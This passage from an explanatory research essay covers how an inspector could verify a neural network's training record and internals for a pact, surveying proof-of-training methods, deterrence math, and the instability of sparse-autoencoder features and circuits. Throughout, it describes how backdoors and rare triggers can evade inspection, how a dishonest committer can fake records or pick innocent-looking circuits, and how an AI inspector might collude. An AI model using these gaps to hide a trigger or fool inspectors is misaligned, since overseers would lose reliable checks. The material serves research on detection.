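In the proof, a defender with the full key, which is information about how the attacker made the program, could compute the correct answer for x* and immediately spot the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might similarly help an inspector, but they have not proved it.

A central argument that ARC's Mike Winer made in 2026 is that analysing a network's finished weights may be hopeless in the worst case if someone can obfuscate them. This is a further reason to build the explanation during training, as "train and explain" proposes, so that the explanation incorporates each fact as the network learns it. If a harmful plan relied on chemistry that the network had learned but people didn't know, the estimate of the danger could then account for that chemistry. Winer believes that extracting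 all these facts from the finished network would be "completely infeasible".

Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed are enough to recreate it, so a short program contains everything there is to know about the network. But running that program means repeating the training. He suggests supplementing it with longer descriptions that take less time to use. He admits that many of these ideas are half-baked and that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case.

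ARC's plan is for developers who want to know the truth about their own networks. A dishonest developer could train a harmless network in front of the inspector and then hand over a different one. To guard against this, the developer would need to supply both the weights and a training record that someone could check against them.

Such records usually rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters even one bit of the original. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes combining the hashes of the training data and steps into a tree and signing the top hash, so that a verifier can later check all or part of the record. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the verifier holds only hashes of the data and of periodic snapshots of the weights. The computing cluster runs the checks, so the verifier doesn't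 see the data or weights themselves.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a way to test whether a training record is genuine. The trainer hands over the data, the code and the snapshots. A hash of the data, combined with a random number the trainer picks, determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. If the trainer later swapped in a different dataset, the starting weights and order would change, and the snapshots would no longer match.

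The verifier also checks how well each snapshot predicts the text used in training just before it was saved. A network retains recent training text best, so the snapshot should predict that text unusually well compared with text it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, trained for 18,000 steps, the test exposed a record spliced together from two training runs and another with invented snapshots. Checking 1 per cent of the data this way takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. The verifier can then repeat any suspicious stretch of training, and this revealed secret data even when it made up only 5 per cent of a stretch.

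These tests have no proof behind them, and a dishonest committer could exploit the remaining gaps. They miss small additions to the data and small edits to the weights, either of which could insert a backdoor. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the results of its own actions, because nobody knows the data in advance. This is a serious limitation for agents, which developers often train this way.

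A cryptographic proof could in principle cover every step of training. One kind, the zero-knowledge proof, convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. But *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single run of a network, because the proof must also cover the calculation of each weight change and the random choices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for a fairly small image network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months.

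Liang and colleagues instead certify the finished network. The trainer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses test texts only after this, and the trainer then proves the network's score on them. For the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof takes 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check.

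Committing to the weights before the tests are chosen prevents the trainer from fitting the network to those tests. An inspector could do the same by choosing its tools at random after the weights are fixed, though a committer that knew the full list of tools could still prepare for all of them. The certificate covers only the chosen texts, so it would miss a rare trigger, and it applies to a rounded copy of the weights. Related systems prove that a committed network produced a particular output, which a partner could use to confirm that the network it inspected is the one that acts.

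A committer that wants to offer a training record therefore has to decide before training begins, because it can't produce a reliable one afterwards if it hasn't prepared. It must fix the random choices in the agreed way, store the data and snapshots, and open them to a verifier or a trusted cluster. Even a flawless record would show only where the weights came from. Training on honest data can still produce a network that breaks the pact in a drought, so the inspector would also have to work out what the network had learned.

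### Making dishonesty unprofitable

A partner may not need an inspection that catches every bad network, because the risk of exposure could keep a committer honest. Choi and colleagues assume that a trainer will lie only if it believes it is very likely to get away with it.

Suppose cheating gains the committer G compared with honesty, exposure cancels the gain and costs it P, and the inspector detects cheating with probability d. Cheating is then worth (1 − d)G − dP on average. This is negative, so honesty pays, when

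d > G / (G + P).

If G is 10 and P is 90, the threshold detection rate is 10/100, or 10 per cent. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, a committer who cheats would gain 10 in 80 per cent of cases and lose 90 in the rest, an average loss of 10. An inspector that misses four out of five bad networks could therefore deter this committer from cheating, although its approval would be weak evidence that any given network was sound.

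The calculation depends on what the committer believes about d. It also assumes that the inspector reports what it finds, which an AI inspector colluding with the committer would not do. Finally, it applies only to deliberate cheating. The penalty can't deter a committer from hiding a drought problem it doesn't know its network has, although it does give the committer a reason to look for one.

Deterrence fails when nobody can impose the penalty. Suppose the committer can drain the reservoir in one night and never needs to deal with anyone in the valley again. Its reputation no longer matters, so the penalty P is only what the partner can seize. If P is 1, the required detection rate rises from 10 to 91 per cent. If P is 0, cheating is profitable on average even when the inspector catches 99 per cent of cheats. Exposure after the breach also comes too late for a partner whose loss is irreversible.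 Such a partner needs to know that this particular committer will keep its word, because a penalty that deters most committers doesn't protect it from one that miscalculates or accepts the risk.

A deposit can restore the penalty if a third party holds it and neither side can seize it. The deposit must be larger than G(1 − d)/d, which is 990 when G is 10 and the detection rate d is 1 per cent. The third party must also be able to tell whether the committer cheated, and weak inspections miss some cheating and flag some honest committers.

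False alarms make honest committers pay for those mistakes. If the inspector wrongly accuses an honest committer with probability a, honesty costs aP on average, and the threshold becomes

d > (G + aP) / (G + P).

If a is 5 per cent and G and P are unchanged, the required detection rate rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. An honest committer also expects to lose 4.5 in penalties, so it won't join a pact that is worth only 4 to it. Reducing P to 10 cuts that expected loss to 0.5 but raises the required detection rate to 52.5 per cent.

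If few committers cheat, most of those accused will be honest. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 committers cheat and the inspector catches half of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it accuses 50 cheats and 495 honest committers. Checking every decision produces false alarms much more often. At the reservoir, checks with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would interrupt an honest agent that makes a thousand decisions a day about once a day. That is 10,000 times as often as the one-in-ten-million trigger would come up.

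## Whether repeated inspections find the same features and circuits

A third party holding a deposit may have to decide whether the committer cheated, and each side will probably bring its own inspector. If the inspectors examine the same weights but report different features and circuits, one may be wrong, or both may be describing the same computation in different terms. Researchers have repeated the same analysis on a single network to study how often the findings differ.

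### Why several dictionaries fit the same activations

To train an SAE, an inspector runs the committer's network on a large amount of text and records the activations h at one layer. The SAE's encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, and its decoder adds up the entries in proportion to their scores. In a TopK SAE, a common design, only the k highest scores count:

ĥ = D · TopK(Eh + e) + d

E and D are the encoder's and decoder's tables of numbers, e and d are lists of constants, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. E and D start with random values. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², as in a standard SAE, but needs no sparsity penalty because k limits the number of active entries.

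Very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, using only a few entries for each activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one entry for each colour and each shape has six entries, and describing a blue square takes two of them. It takes only one in a nine-entry dictionary that lists every combination, so the larger dictionary is sparser, even though "blue square" is not a basic concept. At the reservoir, one inspector might find separate entries for "partner overdrew" and "dry season", while another with a larger dictionary finds a single entry for "partner overdrew in a dry season".

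Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They inserted entries from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 entries into one with 768. Many of the insertions improved the reconstruction because the smaller SAE lacked features, such as one for the phrase "make sure". They then trained another SAE on the entries of a much larger one, and it split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The split was rough, since the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance among the entries. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size is correct and that researchers should pick one to suit the task. An inspector could exploit that choice in a dispute over a pact, so the two sides would do well to agree on a size beforehand.

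### Matching features from two runs

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Training makes small improvements until none are left, and it can end at many different dictionaries. A number called the seed sets the random starting values, and these determine which dictionary training reaches.

Entry 12 in one run has no particular relation to entry 12 in another, so researchers have to match the entries before they can compare runs. They measure how close two entries a and b are by their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose run A has found three directions in a plane, at 0°, 30° and 90°, and run B has found three at 10°, 80° and 100°. The similarities are:

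| | B1 (10°) | B2 (80°) | B3 (100°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | 0.98 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| A2 (30°) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| A3 (90°) | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The simplest rule matches each entry in A to its nearest neighbour in B. A1 and A2 then both match B1, and all three entries in A pass the usual cut-off of 0.7. A one-to-one assignment chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity. This gives A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of about 2.6, but A2–B2 falls below the cut-off. So the runs share three features under the first rule and two under the second. In real dictionaries the two rules nearly always agree, so the simpler rule can usually replace one-to-one matching, which is slow. EleutherAI, an open research group, reported that one-to-one matching took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory for dictionaries of 131,000 entries.

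A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, which is a loose standard for calling two features the same. But random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether features that matched in every run also behaved alike. Matched pairs were active on the same pieces of text, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

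### How much two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared only if one-to-one matching by encoder and by decoder both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only about 30 per cent of them. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller research model, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42 per cent.

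Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. An inspector with a single SAE therefore probably misses many features that an inspector with a different one would find and could explain.

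The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and higher k, and rose with longer training. SAEs that used the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature from one run stable if at least 95 per cent of the other 95 runs contained a match, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. The table gives results for dictionaries of 16,384 entries. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and JumpReLU is a design in which each entry has its own threshold for becoming active.

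| SAE type | Active entries | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The standard SAE is the most repeatable but reproduces the activations least accurately. With more training, the TopK SAE's share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

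### Which features can be ignored

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the unstable features matter. They removed some of the stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, which more than offset the unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions when it ran on the reconstructed activations. Stable features tended to represent phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings, while unstable ones were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic explanations for unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

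This is much more reassuring for someone who wants to understand typical behaviour than for a partner worried about triggers, because a feature that is active only on one odd string of characters hardly affects an average over ordinary text. An attacker might choose such a string as a trigger, so an inspector who discarded the unstable features as noise could throw out the evidence.

Rare features are also the hardest to reproduce. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched features between TopK dictionaries from separate runs on Pythia 160M. Features active more than 26,700 times per million tokens (words or pieces of words) had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for those active between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million. A feature for the trigger that comes up once in ten million decisions would be at or below the bottom of that range, if the SAE learned it at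 all.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their features are. They measure consistency by matching features one to one and averaging the similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs and a close variant scored highest of the designs they tried, at about 0.80. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking, but they used a different measure. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that made each design most consistent, so their figure shows what careful tuning can achieve more than what an inspector should expect from a ready-made SAE.

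They also offer a theorem as a reason for optimism. If an SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly from k entries, and the dictionary never gives two different sparse combinations the same sum, then enough suitable data determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. The theorem calls for k · C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of entries and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 16,384 entries and k = 64, that is about 10³⁶³ examples. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so inspectors can't use the theorem to settle a dispute.

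A partner needs to know whether a reported feature would appear again in a second inspection. Some researchers argue that a feature only has to be useful, and that different dictionaries can be useful in different ways, which is reasonable for exploratory work but does not meet that need. Testing for consistency also helps detect plausible explanations that don't reflect anything the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features still received plausible explanations with high scores, but few of the features recurred between runs.

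Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, and Lim and colleagues found a way to predict which features will recur using six statistics from a single run, such as how often a feature is active and how close its nearest neighbours in the dictionary are. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable. Stability also varied greatly with the settings. In Pythia 70M, 64 per cent of features were stable across three runs at k = 64, but only 3 per cent were at k = 256.

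### Different features in the same subspace

Two inspectors can find entirely different features that span the same region of activation space. Suppose the first inspector finds three features at right angles, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The second finds (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3), also at right angles. No cosine similarity between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so if features must reach 0.7 to count as the same, the inspectors have none in common. Yet either set can describe any point in the same three-dimensional space.

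The two inspectors can also describe the same decision rule. Suppose the network breaks the pact when h₁ + h₂ > 1, where h₁ and h₂ are the amounts of the first inspector's first two features. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the amounts of the second inspector's features, the same rule is (4a₁ − a₂ − a₃)/3 > 1. (The amounts can be negative in this simple geometry, but most SAEs don't allow that.) For the activation (1, 0.5, 0), the second inspector measures a₁ = 1, a₂ = −0.5 and a₃ = 0. Both formulas give 1.5, so both inspectors predict a breach.

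Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in real SAEs. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the main directions they spanned in one run also accounted well for those in other runs. In an artificial test, the researchers built activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe a plane. The test shows that shared subspaces can cause instability, but the researchers don't claim this explains every unstable feature.

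The subspace for GPT-2's unstable features is also large. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the features use, was 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, or about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations at this layer. Two inspectors who agreed only on a subspace that large would have ruled out very few decision rules.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits raise a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could list every possible circuit. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit as a series of logic gates. For example, one inspector might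 say that a network computes "x₁ or x₂, but not both", and another "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. They found 159 matches across the two algorithms, all of which held perfectly when they intervened on the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer of its parts free.

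The disagreement is harmless for the XOR network, because there are only four possible pairs of true-or-false inputs and every explanation gives the right answer for all of them. It is dangerous in networks with too many possible inputs to check, where explanations that agree on the test cases may disagree on other inputs.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task. The task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for one circuit, then for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each preferred the right name every time when it ran alone. They also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good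 alternatives after banning any one of the three.

Neither of the two large circuits is simply a spare copy of the other. When the researchers removed either one, the rest of the network did no better than guessing between the two names, although it still contained over 90 per cent of the other circuit's connections. The test was fairly easy, because a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid account among many, not *the* mechanism. A dishonest committer could therefore search through many faithful circuits and show the partner the one that looks most innocent.

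Other work suggests that circuits with different connections can work the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying an item from earlier in a sequence. They used common words in some extractions and rare words in others, and the resulting circuits differed as if each were specialised. But connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. When the researchers built small networks that did use two different rules, their tests detected the difference.

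These findings are compatible because Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search and found a common core, while Chen and colleagues deliberately made their searches diverge. Two honest inspectors using the same method may therefore agree on much of a circuit, even if someone determined to find a different one could do so.

Inspectors would also have to agree on the details of the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but also largely the same across tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to the opposite conclusion about them from replacing their values with values from other inputs. That paper also found that alternative circuits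 were common when a language model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

### When two interpretations are equivalent

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a definition that could settle some of these disputes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can test for this equivalence without writing the interpretations down.

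To compare two networks, the test makes a variant of the first by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the second network, and repeats this starting from the second network. If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time. The score is 1 if the variant is closer half the time and 0 if it is always closer. For example, if the variant is closer in 190 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.1.

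Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that each followed one of six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different algorithms averaged 0.43 when both sorted the list, and 0.01 when one sorted and the other counted. On the task with John and Mary, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

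After the committer updates its network, a partner could use such a test to check whether the new version still works like the one it inspected. But the test requires a circuit to specify which parts may be altered, and Chen and colleagues showed that the choice of circuit can be fairly arbitrary. The test also compares activations on only a sample of inputs (200 sentences in the John and Mary example), so it would almost certainly miss a rare trigger.

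### What a promise can rest on

Suppose the pact states that the committer will overdraw only when entry 4,071, "partner overdrew", is active. If that entry is typical of the Llama dictionary, a second inspector has only about a 30 per cent chance of finding it. In a dispute, the committer could point to its own dictionary and the partner to another without either of them lying, so a promise that depends on a named feature would not work.

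The two sides could avoid the problem by writing the dictionary into the pact. Anyone could then compute whether entry 4,071 was active and get the same answer. But this would only make the measurement repeatable. The entry might still respond to falling water instead of the partner's conduct, and the network might break the pact through a computation that the dictionary doesn't capture.

A promise about a network's actions doesn't depend on the names inspectors give to features. The inspectors' explanations only have to predict the same choices, and the network has to make those choices. Disagreement about features then matters only if it leads to different predictions, which it didn't in the three-dimensional example. Predicted choices are a better basis for a pact than feature names, and using them makes the instability of SAEs look much less serious. However, the explanations have to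 be complete enough to predict choices, and a list of named features is not.

Agreement between inspectors would show that a finding was not an accident of one seed. How much more it shows depends on how independent the inspectors were. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, started from the same seed, so some of the agreement between those SAEs may come from the shared seed. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data and its order fixed in their studies of seeds, which Lim and colleagues think probably made matching easier. Two inspectors who both use histories from wet years could both be wrong about droughts even if they agree perfectly on the feature "partner overdrew".

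Agreement on predictions has limits too, because a few thousand random histories would almost certainly not include the one-in-ten-million trigger. Disagreements may be more useful, because the inspectors have the weights and can find out who is right. If one explanation is "breaks the pact when the partner overdraws" and the other is "breaks the pact when the water falls fast", the inspectors should look for a history where the predictions differ, such as a drought with an honest partner, and run the network on it. This would expose the drought problem even if every earlier test had missed it. If both explanations leave out a trigger, though, the inspectors would agree on the wrong prediction and have no reason to run the test that would expose it.

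## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Two inspectors can agree and both be wrong. In an ordinary network nobody knows the true mechanism, so a convincing explanation looks just like a correct one. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The testing is much easier if someone has put a mechanism into the network on purpose, because that person has an answer key. (For the AlgZoo networks, everyone knows what they should compute, but nobody planted how.)

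### From three lines of code to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. They compare interpretability research without networks whose mechanism is known to designing a microscope lens without a familiar object to test it on.

The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. One of their examples reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x:

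1. is_x: write 1 if the letter here is x, and 0 otherwise.
2. prevs: select this position and all earlier ones.
3. frac_prevs: average is_x over the selected positions.

If each letter stood for a day at the reservoir and x meant the partner overdrew that day, the network would compute the share of days so far with an overdraft.

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve of them encode the input, and is_x and frac_prevs get one each. Line 1 becomes an MLP that reads the number for "the letter here is x" and writes to is_x. Line 2 becomes a table of attention scores, with 100 for the current position and every earlier one, and 0 for later ones. An attention head gives each position a weight proportional to e raised to its score, so the selected positions share the attention equally and the rest get practically none. Line 3 becomes the part of the same head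 that copies is_x into frac_prevs. For the input "xacx", the network computes:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At position 3, for example, the head gives a third of its attention to each of the first three letters, and the average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3. The network also contains an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, because the two kinds of layer have to alternate. If an inspector's tool included either in the circuit, researchers would know the tool was wrong.

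Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, since every variable has its own place. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that squeezed the residual stream into fewer numbers. The letter-counting network needed only 6 of its 14. A compressed network that sorted numbers was still almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, apparently because it encoded where each number should go differently. The original's known mechanism therefore no longer exactly described the compressed network. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar for inspection methods.

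### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to let training set a network's weights while keeping its mechanism known. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified circuit for the task with John and Mary.

The researchers assigned each step of the program to particular heads or MLPs. During training, they ran the program and the network on the same input, replaced the value of one step in both with its value from another input, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. Parts of the network outside the circuit could still influence the answer, so they also swapped activations in those parts and penalised any change in the output. Training continued until every swap had the right effect on a validation set. The resulting weights looked much more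 like those of ordinary networks than compiled weights do.

Gupta and colleagues then tested five ways of finding circuits on 16 of the networks. The two best were ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, and EAP with integrated gradients, a version of attribution patching. Attribution patching is a faster method that estimates the effect of an intervention from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes), and this version uses several gradients instead of one. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between these two methods, so tests on networks whose mechanism is known can settle questions that other evidence leaves open.

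Testing a method on networks with planted circuits can also make it look worse than it is. The simpler version of attribution patching, which takes a single gradient, did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. If so, the method failed because of how they planted the circuits, and it might do better on an ordinary network.

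Even the people who planted a mechanism can't be sure that it is the whole mechanism on unfamiliar inputs, which is a serious gap for a partner worried about droughts. Training made the parts outside the circuit irrelevant on the task's own inputs, but not necessarily on others. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping in values from other inputs, some of those parts did affect the output. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

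### Dictionaries with a known answer

These networks are too small to test SAEs on, because each performs only one task and has few features. Researchers instead generate artificial activations by adding up features they chose.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and combined about 20 of them in each example. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE), each with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

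Korznikov and colleagues then varied how often each feature appeared, from about one example in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types now reproduced 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, because missing a rare feature barely affects the average error. The trigger that comes up once in ten million decisions would be about 30 times rarer than the rarest feature in this test.

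*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic version with 16,384 features. Some features can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and some tend to occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 entries, because real language models probably contain more features than any SAE has entries. The researchers scored each entry on how well it detected its best-matching feature, using F1, which counts both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Ordinary probes, trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974.

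The type of dictionary that reproduced the activations most accurately was poor at detecting features, and the best detector reproduced the activations poorly. An inspector who chose a dictionary for its reconstruction could therefore end up with one that misses features. Probes are the better choice when the inspector can label examples, such as histories in which the partner overdrew, but an inspector can't label examples of a trigger they don't know about.

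Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider their data a best case for SAEs, because every feature in it is a direction in activation space. An SAE's failures on this data are therefore more informative than its successes. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include in such data.

### Scores that partly random dictionaries can match

For a real language model, there is no list of true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues got around this by building dictionaries that they knew to be partly arbitrary. In one version, the entries kept their random starting directions throughout training. In another, each entry could turn by at most about 37 degrees. A third version fixed the encoder, which decides when each entry is active. If the usual tests measured whether an SAE had learned the model's features, fully trained SAEs should have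 done far better than these. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they did not:

| Test (1 is best) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well automatic descriptions predict when entries are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The problem is with the tests, because a committer could offer a partly random dictionary as its explanation and the partner could hardly tell from these scores. Trained dictionaries may still be meaningful, and even the partly random ones learned something, since training set the parts that weren't fixed.

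In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of the tests. One of these, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on deliberately biased data, such as a set where all the doctors are men. It then deletes the SAE's dictionary entries most associated with the bias and measures how much of the bias disappears. When the test deleted 500 entries, scores fell as the SAE trained. On artificial data with known features, better dictionaries also tended to score lower when the test deleted many entries.

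The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even this separated SAEs of similar design poorly. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several common tests, a different variant scored best for each seed. SAEBench can separate very different designs, but researchers who use it to choose between similar ones may be choosing by luck.

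### Shared benchmarks on language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods on the same language models and tasks. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include the John and Mary sentences, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Anyone can submit results, which the organisers score on hidden test data.

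One half of the benchmark is about finding circuits. A circuit's faithfulness is

f = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(full network) − M(nothing)),

where M measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer, and activations from a contrasting input replace everything outside the circuit. A method must supply circuits of many sizes, and its score is the average distance between f and 1, so 0 is best. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods 0.02 or 0.03. On hard science questions in Llama, the best score was 0.18.

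These scores measure how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, not whether it is the right circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a network trained around a known circuit for the John and Mary task, and measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. EAP with integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.44. Activation patching, applied to each connection in turn, scored only 0.28, although it had the best score on the same task in GPT-2. It is slow, so the researchers gave it fewer examples, which may partly explain the low score. The two networks are different, so the result doesn't show that the GPT-2 circuit is wrong. But an inspector who trusted the method because of its GPT-2 score would have done worse than chance on the network whose circuit is known.

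The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. The method first selects a candidate for the part of the network's activations that stores the carry. The network then computes 17 + 25 with that part replaced by its values from 30 + 47. If the method has found the carry, the answer should drop from 42 to 32.

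The best of the original methods was distributed alignment search, which uses a hypothesis about the steps of the calculation to learn which directions to swap. Its accuracy was about 95 per cent on average for the chosen answer in simple multiple-choice questions. For the carry, its accuracy was 54 per cent in Llama and 31 per cent in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and suggest that these models may not have a carry variable at all. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the method missed the variable or there was nothing to find. An inspector who finds no sign of a trigger faces the same uncertainty. SAE features did no better in these tests than raw neurons, which need no dictionary.

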